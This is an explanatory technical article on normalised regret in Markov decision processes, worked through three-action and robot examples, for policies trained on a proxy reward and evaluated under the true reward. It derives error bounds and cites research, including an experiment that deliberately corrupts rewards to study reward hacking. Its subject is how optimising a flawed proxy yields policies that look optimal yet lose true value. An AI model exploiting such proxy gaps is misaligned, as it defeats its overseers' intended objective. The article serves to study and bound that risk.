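# Normalised regret under the true reward in Markov decision processes, and why it is hard to bound

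## What is the regret of a policy in a Markov decision process?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act, by trial and error, from a numerical reward. The program's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The regret of a policy is the total reward the best possible policy would collect, minus the total this policy collects. Normalised regret rescales this difference so that it is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

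Regret is easy to define, but it is hard to keep small in the common case where people train a policy on one reward function and judge it by another. They usually do this because the reward function they care about is not available for training. The policy can score very well on the first reward function and still have large regret under the second.

### States, actions and return

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse, each state describes the robot's position, load and battery charge. The actions are the things it can do next, such as driving forward or docking at the charger. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. On a wet floor, for example, driving forward might move the robot one metre with probability 0.9 and leave its wheels spinning with probability 0.1. The process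 is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. An initial distribution gives the probability of starting in each state. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action a in each state s, perhaps 1 for setting down a parcel at the right door and −0.01 for each metre of driving.

The last component is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that comes t steps from now has weight γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a parcel delivered now counts 1, one delivered at the next step counts 0.9, and one delivered ten steps from now counts about 0.35. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which is 1/(1−γ), or 10. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) excludes both extremes. At γ = 1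 the infinite sums may not converge, and at γ = 0 only the first reward counts, so the problem is hardly sequential.

A policy π gives, for each state, the probability of each action. "Below 20% charge, head for the charger; otherwise fetch the nearest parcel" is a policy that happens to leave nothing to chance. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average:

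J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + ... ]

The average is over the starting state, the random transitions and any randomness in the policy. In some papers, the reward also depends on the next state. As Skalse points out, averaging such a reward over the possible next states turns it into one of the form R(s, a) without changing any policy's return, although the conversion is valid only for the transition function used in the averaging.

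If the numbers of states and actions are finite, a best policy always exists, and at least one best policy does not randomise. The same is true of worst policies, because a worst policy is a best policy when the sign of every reward is flipped. "Best" here means highest return from the given starting distribution, so a best policy can still choose badly in states it never visits. For example, a robot that never enters the loading bay loses no return by having a bad plan for it, but that plan could lower its return if the starting distribution changed.

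### Return as a weighted sum of rewards

The definition of return follows a policy through time. A second way of writing it drops time altogether and asks only how often the policy does each thing. The occupancy measure μ of a policy gives every state-action pair its discounted visiting frequency:

μ(s, a) = (1−γ) · Σₜ γ^t · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

The factor (1−γ) makes the frequencies sum to 1. Suppose the robot starts in a corridor, spends its first step driving to the charger, and then waits there forever. With γ = 0.9, the pair "corridor, drive" has occupancy 0.1, the pair "charger, wait" has 0.9, and every other pair has 0.

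To get from here to the return, note that the expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of being at that pair at step t times the reward there. Multiply by γ^t, add up over t, and change the order of the two sums. What stands next to each R(s, a) is then exactly μ(s, a)/(1−γ), so

J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) · Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

If the robot's reward is −1 for driving and 0.5 for each step of waiting, the formula gives 10 × (0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5) = 3.5. Adding up the weighted rewards step by step also gives 3.5, since the robot gets −1 at the start and then 0.5 per step, with weights that sum to 9.

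The formula is useful because it separates two things that the first definition mixes. The policy and the environment determine μ. The reward function enters only as a list of weights, and it enters linearly. One can therefore hold a policy fixed, swap one reward function for another, and see directly how the return changes. (The occupancy measures of all policies together also form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces.)

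Conventions vary, which can make bounds harder to compare. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes the factor (1−γ) in the return as well, so the return is the average reward under μ. Skalse leaves the factor out of the occupancy measure, as does *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), so the measure's entries sum to 1/(1−γ).

### Training on one reward, judging by another

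So far there has been one reward function, but there are usually two. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate why with a self-driving car. A reward function that fully captured good driving would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort, traffic law and much else that is difficult to measure. Nobody can write that function down, so an engineer writes an approximation or learns one from data.

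The true reward, R, is the function that people want to maximise, and the proxy reward is the function they give to the training algorithm. In the traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues study, a few automated cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true reward there is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, and a natural proxy is average speed. A designer would choose speed because the two are correlated under typical human driving.

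The procedure has two steps. First, someone writes a proxy reward by hand or learns one from data, such as human comparisons of behaviour. Then an optimisation algorithm searches for a policy with a high return under the proxy. The true reward is used only afterwards, to evaluate the policy that the search found.

The same definition applies to language models if the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a simple method in which the model writes N responses and a proxy picks one. The method's regret is the expected true reward of the optimal policy minus that of the policy that results from this selection.

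Nobody can compute this gap in a real application if the true reward is unknown. In theoretical work, researchers instead prove bounds that hold for any true reward within stated limits. In experiments, they choose a true reward themselves and hide it from the training algorithm. Even when the true reward is known, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues argue in *STARC* (2023), optimising a learned reward just to test it takes a lot of computation, and a poor score could mean either that the reward was wrong or that the optimiser failed. Theoretical work often assumes that the optimiser succeeds. For instance, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave and colleagues, 2020) bounds the regret under one reward of a policy that is exactly optimal for another.

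### Regret and normalised regret

With J always computed from the true reward, the regret of a policy π is

max J − J(π)

where the maximum runs over all policies. Regret in this form has the units of the reward, so a regret of 2 could be trivial or disastrous. Normalised regret divides it by the return range, the distance between the best and the worst achievable return:

(max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J)

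Karwowski and colleagues get the same scale by first rescaling the rewards so that the worst policy has a return of 0 and the best has a return of 1. Normalised regret is then 1 minus the policy's rescaled return.

Normalised regret is undefined when every policy earns the same return, because the regret and the return range are then both 0. Skalse calls such a reward function trivial. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. Skalse and colleagues avoid dividing by the return range by multiplying the bound by it instead. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026), which applies the same normalisation to a learner that chooses among acceptance thresholds, sets the normalised regret to zero in this case. The choice matters little, since all policies are equally good under a trivial reward.

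### An example with three actions

An MDP with a single state and three actions is enough to show most of what can go wrong. The actions a, b and c have true rewards 1, 0.8 and 0. Because the state never changes, this is a bandit problem, a term Murphy (2024) also uses this way in *Reinforcement Learning*. A policy's occupancy measure is then just its list of action probabilities. As *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) notes for problems with a fixed state, always taking an action with reward r gives a return of r/(1−γ), which is ten times the reward when γ = 0.9.

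| Policy | Return | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always b | 8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Each action with probability 1/3 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Always c | 0 | 10 | 1 |

For any other mixture, the normalised regret is 0.2 times the probability of b plus the probability of c.

Suppose that training uses a proxy with rewards 0.9, 1 and 0. The best policy for this proxy always chooses b. It gets the maximum proxy return, 10, but has a normalised regret of 0.2. If the proxy instead gives c a reward of 1.1 and gives a and b their true rewards, its optimal policy always chooses c and has the worst possible regret. Optimisation succeeded perfectly in both cases. The confusion that Skalse and colleagues warn about can also happen in the other direction. If the proxy equals the true reward but training is unfinished, a policy that still picks b half the time and a otherwise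 has a normalised regret of 0.1, all of it due to the incomplete training.

Normalised regret also differs from a policy's percentile rank, because it measures how much return is lost rather than how many policies do worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately corrupts a reward function. It picks a policy whose true return is in the bottom quarter and adds a bonus to the three transitions that policy visits most, large enough to make the new optimal policy a bad one. Doing this three times gives proxies whose optimal policies lie at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return, but those percentiles don't tell us the policies' regret. In the three-action example, always choosing b beats one of the other two fixed choices. If we add a hundred more actions with reward 0, it beats 101 of the other 102, but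 its normalised regret is still 0.2.

### Regret of a finished policy and regret during learning

Much of the literature instead uses "regret" to mean cumulative regret, the total loss from a program's choices in online learning, where it learns while it acts. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this loss relative to a strategy that always selects the best option. For MDPs without discounting, *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares what an optimal policy would collect in T steps with what the learner collects in the same T steps. A good online algorithm has cumulative regret that grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Murphy notes that cumulative regret is the more common meaning in reinforcement learning, and that the loss at the last step alone is called simple regret.

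Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, explain the difference with two kinds of product test. In a medical trial, a wrong treatment harms the patients being tested, so losses during the trial matter. A cosmetics company testing formulas for a cream cares only about the one it finally sells.

The two measures can disagree about which learner is better. In the three-action example, suppose one learner tries each action ten times and then always chooses a. Without discounting, it loses 10 × 0.2 on b and 10 × 1 on c, a total of 12, and it ends with an optimal policy, which has a normalised regret of 0. A second learner always chooses b. After 50 steps it has lost only 50 × 0.2 = 10, but its policy has a normalised regret of 0.2.

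Bubeck and colleagues prove that a bandit algorithm with a smaller guaranteed cumulative regret must sometimes have a larger simple regret, because reliably finding the best option takes many trials of bad ones. An algorithm with the best possible cumulative regret, which grows logarithmically with the number of rounds n, can reduce its simple regret only at a polynomial rate, whereas trying all options equally often reduces it exponentially fast. If a learner recommends each option with a probability equal to the share of rounds it spent on that option, its expected simple regret is its expected cumulative regret divided by n.

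Recent work sometimes reports both cumulative regret and the gap of the final policy. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026), which studies systems that move under continuous random noise, finds that cumulative regret grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of episodes. It reports a final policy gap of 0.05% to 0.08% of a reference cost.

Regret under the true reward is closest to simple regret, since it too scores one finished policy and ignores losses during learning. But a bandit learner observes samples of the reward by which it will be judged, so with enough well-chosen trials its simple regret goes to zero. A policy trained on a fixed proxy never observes the true reward, so further training can't correct the proxy's errors. If the proxy ranks b above a, more training only makes the policy more certain to choose b, and its normalised regret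 settles at 0.2.

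## Why divide by the gap between the best and the worst policy?

If we multiply every reward in the three-action example by ten, always choosing b loses 20 instead of 2, although the policy is no worse than before. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives this as a reason to divide by the return range and calls the result "proportional regret".

### Scaling and shifting the reward

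Normalised regret doesn't change if we replace the true reward R by mR + d, where m is positive and d is any constant. An extra d at every step adds d/(1−γ) to the return, so a policy that had return J(π) now has mJ(π) + d/(1−γ). The shift is the same for every policy, so it disappears when we subtract one return from another, and every gap between two policies is multiplied by m. Normalised regret is one such gap divided by another, so m cancels.

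In the three-action example with γ = 0.9, setting m = 5 and d = 2 changes the returns of a, b and c from 10, 8 and 0 to 70, 60 and 20. The regret of b is now 10 and the return range is 50, so the normalised regret is still 0.2.

Dividing by the best return alone would remove the effect of m but not of d. Policy b would score 0.2 before the change and 10/70, or about 0.14, after it. If we subtracted 1 from each of the original rewards, the best return would be 0 and we could not divide by it.

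Multiplying the reward by a negative number swaps the best and worst policies, so a normalised regret of x becomes 1 − x. If the true reward could be either R or −R, and the policy cannot depend on which it is, then its normalised regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. Guaranteeing a normalised regret below 0.5 therefore requires some information about the true reward.

A fixed scale also makes it possible to prove bounds that hold for every reward function. Raw regret has no such bound unless all policies are equally good, because multiplying the reward by a positive constant multiplies the regret by the same constant. The same thesis proves a bound on normalised regret for all rewards that depend only on the state. A policy acts for t steps without knowing the reward, and can always return to its starting state within k steps. A supervisor then replaces it with an optimal policy.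 The normalised regret of the whole sequence is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), which is about 0.27 when γ = 0.9, t = 2 and k = 1.

### Potential shaping and redistribution over next states

A robot that gets a reward only for delivering a parcel may wander for a long time before it finds any reward. Designers often add hints, such as a bonus for getting closer to the door. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is a way of adding hints without changing which policies are better than which. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for going from s to the next state s′ to

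R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the added terms sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + ...

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every policy's return therefore falls by the average potential of the starting state. All policies have the same starting distribution, so this is another constant shift and does not change normalised regret.

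The robot that drives from a corridor to its charger and then waits there had a return of 3.5. If the corridor has a potential of 1 and the charger a potential of 2, driving earns an extra 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and each step of waiting loses 0.2. The waiting steps have weights that sum to 9, so the return changes by 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, to 2.5. A robot that stayed in the corridor forever would lose 0.1 per step, which also adds up to −1 after discounting. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single moves around a loop can still carry positive bonuses. However, the robot can't raise its total by repeating the loop.

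The argument holds only if the policies start from the same distribution. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that, without a time limit, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for shaping to preserve every comparison. If episodes end, nothing cancels the last potential, so a robot could gain by finishing in a high-potential state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore requires the potential to be zero in all terminal states.

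Redistribution over next states is a different change, and it applies when the reward depends on where an action leads. On the wet floor, driving forward moves the robot nine times out of ten and otherwise spins its wheels. A reward of 1 for moving and 0 for spinning averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for moving and 9 for spinning. Replacing the first with the second changes no policy's return, because the return depends only on the average reward for each state and action. This equivalence depends on how often the wheels spin. On a dry floor, where they never spin, driving forward gets a reward of 1 under the first scheme and 0 under the second.

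### Which reward functions rank all policies alike?

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that in a finite MDP where every state is reachable, two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive constant. This covers adding a constant d to every reward, which is the same as potential shaping with Φ = −d/(1−γ) in every state.

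None of the three changes affects normalised regret, so if two reward functions put all policies in the same order, they also give every policy the same normalised regret. Unlike most orders, this one determines relative distances, because it includes policies that randomise. In the three-action example, choosing a with probability 0.8 and c with probability 0.2 gives a return of 8, the same as always choosing b. Any reward function with the same order must have the same tie, so the reward of b must be 80% of the way from that of c to that of a, and the normalised regret of b must be 0.2. Skalse and colleagues compare this to utility theory, where preferences between lotteries fix a utility function up to its zero point and its unit.

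Having the same best policies is a much weaker condition. If we lower the reward of b from 0.8 to 0.1, a is still optimal, but the normalised regret of b rises to 0.9. The original theorem about shaping concerned optimal policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* restates it as a guarantee that shaping preserves them in every environment, and that when nothing is known about the environment, the only other changes to the reward sure to do so are positive scaling and constant shifts.

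Reward functions that rank policies the same way can be numerically far apart, since one may be a million times the other. They can also be arbitrarily close. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that any neighbourhood of a reward function, however small, contains infinitely many others with the same ranking. Useful distances between reward functions therefore cancel out changes that preserve the ranking before comparing the functions.

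### The range of the reward is not the return range

The return range is never more than the range of the reward function (its largest value minus its smallest) divided by 1−γ, but it can be far less. Dividing by the reward range would be convenient, because a designer can often read it off, but it would not account for this difference.

A robot rides in a lift that alternates between two floors whatever the robot does. The reward is 1000 on the upper floor and −1000 on the lower one, plus 0.01 for every step on which the robot keeps its lamp off. The rewards span about 2000, so with γ = 0.9 the returns could span about 20,000. But the robot controls only the lamp, so the best and worst policies differ in return by 0.01/(1−0.9) = 0.1. A robot that always leaves the lamp on loses all of that 0.1. Dividing the loss by 20,000 gives 0.000005, whereas dividing it by the gap between the best and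 worst policies gives a normalised regret of 1, the maximum.

Skalse and colleagues argue for dividing by the return range because, as they show, the overall size of a reward function, which some earlier regret bounds use as their scale, can be arbitrarily large while the return range is arbitrarily small. They consider a loss nearly as big as the return range serious, however large the rewards are. I think this is right for judging how well the policy used the choices it had. But whether anyone should care about the lamp also depends on the absolute size of the loss, which the division removes.

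### What the divisor hides

Normalised regret depends on the worst policy as well as the best, so it can change even when the policy being evaluated and the rewards it receives stay the same. If we remove action c from the three-action example, the worst return rises from 0 to 8 and the return range shrinks to 2. Always choosing b still earns 2 less than the best policy, but its normalised regret rises from 0.2 to 1.

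A disastrous option has the opposite effect. Suppose that the best policy returns 10, a random policy returns 0 and the worst returns −1000. The random policy's normalised regret is 10/1010, or about 0.01, even though it has learned nothing. A guarantee of normalised regret below 0.05 would allow a return of about −40, far worse than acting at random. Real tasks often have terrible outcomes that are easy to avoid, and in such tasks a small normalised regret can guarantee very little.

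Averaging over many decisions can also hide how much was lost in each one. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) simulates a program that learns a person's priorities from forced choices between candidates, then picks one of five candidates in each new case. Because some cases have low stakes, the paper averages the regret and the range separately, then divides the average regret by the average range. Suppose one case has a range of 0.01 and the program loses all of it, while another has a range of 1 and it loses nothing. Dividing the averages gives about 0.01, but averaging the two normalised regrets gives about 0.5. The first figure suits someone who cares about total value, and the second suits someone who wants each case to count equally.

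In one simulation, people who can't decide pick the candidate most like themselves. The learned rule then loses 2.6% of the available range on average, and its largest loss in a single case is 39% of the largest range.

### Other scales

The alternatives avoid some of these problems but have others. The table shows scores for the policy that always chooses b, with and without the bad action c. "Random" means choosing uniformly among the available actions. Lower is better in every row except the last, where higher is better.

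| Scale | With c | Without c | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw regret | 2 | 2 | Outcomes in a meaningful unit |
| Regret ÷ best return | 0.2 | 0.2 | Returns with a natural zero |
| Regret ÷ return range | 0.2 | 1 | Theorems, and comparisons between environments |
| Regret ÷ (best − random return) | 0.5 | 2 | Benchmarks that ask what training added |
| Improvement over random ÷ spread of reward | 0.46 | −1 | Data from an existing policy |

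Raw regret is the best choice when its unit already means something. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) measures what is lost by choosing robot policies with an imperfect evaluator, and reports the loss in percentage points of real success rate. Readers know what five percentage points means, and dividing by the gap between the best and worst available policies would only obscure it. When a reward is made of arbitrary bonuses and penalties, raw regret has no such meaning, so dividing by the gap is more useful. Dividing is also more useful for comparisons across environments with different rewards, which is how *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses it.

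Some scores replace the worst policy with a more sensible baseline. Video-game benchmarks often set a random player at 0 and a human at 1. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of when chatbots should ask clarifying questions, divides regret by the gap between a reference strategy and the best strategy that answers at once. It also sets a small minimum for the divisor, in case asking questions would gain nothing. If regret is divided by the gap between the best policy and a random one, the disaster in the earlier example becomes obvious, because the random policy scores 1 and the worst policy scores 101. But this scale has no upper limit, and a random baseline shifts when the set of actions changes. A human baseline is steadier, but a policy can beat it, so it doesn't show how much is still achievable.

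The last row follows Laidlaw and colleagues, who divide a policy's improvement over the base policy by the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy, and state their guarantee for training on a proxy in these units. An evaluator can estimate this standard deviation by scoring a sample of the base policy's behaviour, without finding the best or worst policy. Scaling or shifting the reward doesn't change the score, but potential shaping does. For the robot that drives to its charger, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.45 before the shaping described above and 0.15 after it. With that robot as the base policy, any improvement scores three times as high after shaping, although the gap between any two policies is the same as before.

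### Why the worst return is seldom known

In a small MDP with a known reward, a solver can find the worst policy exactly by flipping the sign of every reward and solving for the optimal policy. In a large MDP, this requires a second full training run to minimise the true reward. Nobody would do that with a real robot, and with a language model it would mean searching for the most harmful response possible. The search also needs the true reward, which is usually unavailable.

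An incomplete search makes the return range look too small. If the best return is known, the computed normalised regret is then too high, which is a cautious error. Using the theoretical limits of the reward instead makes the range look too large and the regret too low. In the lift example, this reduced a total loss to a normalised regret of 0.000005.

Theorems can avoid the problem by leaving the return range in the formula as an unknown. Multiplying a bound on normalised regret by the range gives a bound on raw regret, as in *Learning from Acceptance*. Converting a bound on raw regret into a useful bound on normalised regret is harder, because we also need to know that the range is not tiny.

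## Does a small error on every state and action guarantee small regret?

It does, provided that the error is small compared with how much the policy's choices can change the return. The uniform error ε is the largest difference between the proxy reward and the true reward over all state-action pairs. If a robot's proxy reward has ε = 0.1, it is off by at most 0.1 on each step, whatever the robot does, even if the robot has never tried it before.

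### Deriving the bound

Write R̂ for the proxy reward and Ĵ(π) for the return of policy π under it. Swapping the reward function doesn't change where a policy goes, so both returns use the same occupancy measure μ, and

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) · Σ μ(s, a) (R̂(s, a) − R(s, a))

Every difference in the sum lies between −ε and ε. The occupancies add up to 1, so the weighted average of the differences also lies between −ε and ε. The two returns of any policy therefore differ by at most ε/(1−γ).

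Now let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best policy under the proxy. Then

J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε/(1−γ) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε/(1−γ) ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε/(1−γ)

The first inequality switches from the true reward to the proxy, which costs at most ε/(1−γ). The second holds because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̂. The third switches back to the true reward, at the same cost as before. The regret of π̂ is thus at most 2ε/(1−γ), and dividing by the return range gives

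normalised regret ≤ 2ε / ((1−γ) × return range)

If training stops early, at a policy whose proxy return is η below the best, the middle step adds at most η and the bound on raw regret becomes 2ε/(1−γ) + η. The same argument shows that if two policies' proxy returns differ by more than 2ε/(1−γ), the one with the higher proxy return also has the higher true return.

### The bound is tight

In the three-action example, a, b and c have true rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, and with γ = 0.9 the return range is 10. For ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.2/(0.1 × 10) = 0.2. A proxy with this error can lower a to 0.9 and raise b to 0.9. Always choosing b then ties for optimal under the proxy, and its normalised regret is 0.2, which equals the bound. With ε = 0.101, the proxy can break the tie by lowering a to 0.899 and raising b to 0.901. Then b is the only best choice, its regret is still 0.2, and the bound is only slightly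 higher, at 0.202.

Without action c, the return range is 2 and the same error gives a bound of 0.2/(0.1 × 2) = 1. A policy that is optimal under the proxy that ties a and b can still choose b. Always choosing b is now the worst policy under the true reward, even though the proxy's error is only 0.1 on rewards of about 1.

The bound can be loose in a particular MDP. Any error below 0.1 leaves a ahead of b, so the regret is 0, but with c available the bound for ε = 0.09 is 0.18. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a gap between the best return among them and the next best. If 2ε/(1−γ) is smaller than that gap, the proxy's optimal policy is also truly optimal. The gap is usually tiny in a large MDP, so this seldom helps.

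### What each factor does

The factor 2 appears because the proxy can both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one that training selects. If the proxy never overestimates, the third inequality holds without an error term and the factor disappears. More generally, adding the same constant to every reward creates no regret, so only the spread of the errors matters. For example, a proxy that is 5 too high everywhere has a uniform error of 5, but optimising it causes no regret.

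The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because the same error can recur at every step. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In the three-action example, the factor doesn't affect normalised regret, because the return range grows by the same factor. It matters when one early decision determines the true return but the proxy's errors continue afterwards.

Suppose a robot delivers its only parcel to the right door, for a reward of 1, or to the wrong door, for a reward of 0, and then waits there forever with a true reward of 0. The return range is 1 for any discount factor. Suppose also that a proxy reward is 0.05 too low on every step of the first plan and 0.05 too high on every step of the second. With γ = 0.9, the discounted errors add up to 0.5 on each plan, so both plans have a proxy return of 0.5 and choosing the wrong door is also optimal under the proxy. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.005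 per step has the same effect.

One response is to train with a shorter horizon than the true one. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) studies this for rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations. Its bound on the loss has one term for errors in the learned reward, which grows with the training horizon, and one for planning with the wrong discount factor, which shrinks as the training horizon approaches the true one. An intermediate horizon balances the two, and the paper's experiments on four tasks agree with this. But the bound is a weak guarantee. If the true discount factor is 0.99, training with 0.98 adds half of the largest possible return to the bound.

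The return range is in the denominator, so the guarantee is empty if the policy's choices have little effect on the return. The bound is below 1 only if ε is less than half of (1−γ) times the return range. For the robot in the lift, whose lamp changes the return by at most 0.1, ε must be below 0.005, while the rewards span 2000. A proxy accurate to one part in ten thousand of that span could still have an error of 0.2, which is forty times too large to guarantee anything about the lamp.

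### A tiny reward and its negative

No fixed error is small enough to guarantee small regret for every true reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward function by a tiny positive number k, and then by −k, gives two reward functions that are almost identical numerically but rank policies in opposite orders.

With k = 0.001, the three actions have rewards 0.001, 0.0008 and 0 in one version and −0.001, −0.0008 and 0 in the other. The two versions never differ by more than 0.002, yet c is the best action under the second and has a normalised regret of 1 under the first. This doesn't contradict the bound. The return range under the first reward is only 0.01, so the bound is 2 × 0.002/(0.1 × 0.01) = 4, which is above the maximum possible normalised regret of 1.

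Measuring the difference with another norm doesn't help, because every norm shrinks in proportion to k, whether it takes the largest entry, adds up the entries or squares them first. We therefore can't tell whether an error of 0.002 is good or bad until we know the return range.

### Errors in values and in the environment

Similar bounds are much older than the current interest in proxy rewards. Many reinforcement learning programs estimate the optimal value of each state, which is the best expected return achievable from that state. They then act greedily, choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, improve a 1987 result of Bertsekas on the loss from acting this way. They assume finitely many states and actions, a discount factor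 γ below 1, and known rewards and transition probabilities. If the estimate is within ε of the optimal value in every state, the greedy policy's expected return is at most 2γε/(1−γ) below the optimal policy's from any starting state.

The proof starts from the state where the loss, L, is largest. The estimates may be ε too high after one action and ε too low after the other, and both errors are discounted by γ because they are one step away. The greedy choice can therefore be worse than the optimal one by at most 2γε. The loss from the next state onward is at most L, which is discounted to γL. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γε/(1−γ). If a program instead estimates the value of each action directly, it doesn't need to know the rewards or transition probabilities, and the bound becomes 2ε/(1−γ).

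Singh and Yee also allow the rewards in the greedy step to be off by up to α, which raises the bound to (2γε + 2α)/(1−γ). If a proxy reward has uniform error α, the optimal values computed from it can be off by up to α/(1−γ), and substituting that for ε gives 2α/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.9, this is ten times the bound derived above. The direct argument gives a smaller bound because it uses the fact that π̂ is exactly optimal for the proxy, whereas Singh and Yee's result allows the errors in the values to be unrelated to the errors in the rewards.

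A policy can fail completely and still lose little return. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away. With γ = 0.9, that reward is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only about 0.005. Its normalised regret is 1, which describes the failure better. But a proxy's uniform error must be below about 0.00026 to guarantee anything about normalised regret here.

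The simulation lemma also covers errors in the transition function. Kearns and Singh (2002) needed it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an algorithm that builds a model of an unknown environment by exploring it. Their lemma assumes that the model has the same states as the environment, and that each state's average reward and each transition probability are within α of their true values. To keep every policy's discounted return within ε of its true value, α must be of the order of (ε/(NTG))², where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps the analysis looks ahead, and G is the largest possible return in T steps. T must be at least ln(V/ε)/(1−γ), where V is the largest possible discounted return. If ε is 1% of V, this minimum is about 4.6/(1−γ), or 46 steps for γ = 0.9.

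Most later work uses a simpler form, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate and then improve. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's rewards are within ε of the true ones. In every state, the differences between the true and modelled probabilities of the next states, ignoring their signs, add up to at most τ. Any policy's return in the model then differs from its true return by at most

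ε/(1−γ) + γτ/(2(1−γ)²)

The first term comes from the basic bound. The second has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ) because a wrong transition can lose the whole remaining return, not just one step's reward. As before, the policy that is optimal in the model loses at most twice the sum of the two terms.

The second term grows quickly. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.04, the model puts up to 2% of the probability in the wrong place at each step, and the term is 198, although no return can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr trace this to the standard proof, which lets the model misplace another 2% at every step even when there is nothing left to misplace. They instead keep track of how much the true and modelled distributions still overlap, which after t steps is at least (1 − τ/2)^t. Their bound,

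1/(1−γ) − (1−ε)/(1 − γ(1−τ/2)),

gives about 66 in the same case if the rewards are exact.

An example with two states attains this bound. In the true environment, both states are absorbing, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. In the model, the first state has reward 1 − ε and a probability of τ/2 per step of moving to the second. When τ = 0, only the reward has errors, and the new bound is ε/(1−γ), which is no improvement on the old one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the new bound to calculate how far ahead it is safe to plan with an imperfect model.

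### Why a uniform error is hard to certify

Using any of these guarantees requires knowing the size of the error. For value estimates, Singh and Yee describe a way to bound it, which is to recalculate each state's value from the rewards and the estimated values of the next states. The largest change, divided by 1−γ, is an upper limit on the error. Nothing similar works for a proxy reward, because the check takes the rewards as given. Finding the error in the rewards requires comparing them with the true reward.

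Knowing the limits on the rewards doesn't help much either. If both reward functions lie between 0 and 1, they differ by at most 1 on every state and action, so we can take ε = 1. But the range of returns is then at most 1/(1−γ), so the bound on normalised regret is at least 2.

In a small environment, one can measure the rewards and transitions for every state and action. Kearns and Singh calculate how many visits to each state are enough for their lemma, and this number grows with the fourth power of the number of states. Most of those visits are needed to learn the transitions. Learning only the rewards takes far fewer samples, but it still takes some for every state and action. Kearns and Singh do not address environments too large for a table of states.

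In theory, learning the reward from demonstrations takes no less data. For an environment with 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.99, where any deterministic policy might be the expert's, the bound of Xu and colleagues requires about 12 million demonstrated actions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a loss below half of the largest possible return. A table with an entry for every state and action is infeasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a single prompt has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

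Random sampling can't reliably show that ε is small, because ε is the maximum error over all state-action pairs. If the proxy is badly wrong on one pair in a million, 10,000 random checks will miss that pair 99% of the time. The average error on test data can therefore be low even when the maximum error is enormous. Training favours actions with high proxy rewards, so if the proxy overestimates the reward on that pair, training is much more likely than a random check to find it.

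Theorists therefore tend to assume a uniform bound on the error. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), which analyses bandit problems where the best action depends on a context, assumes that some function available to the learner is uniformly close to the true reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* uses a family of error measures with a parameter β. Increasing β gives large errors more weight, and in the limit only the largest error counts. The paper takes the estimated reward as given and assumes that its error is finite under the chosen measure.

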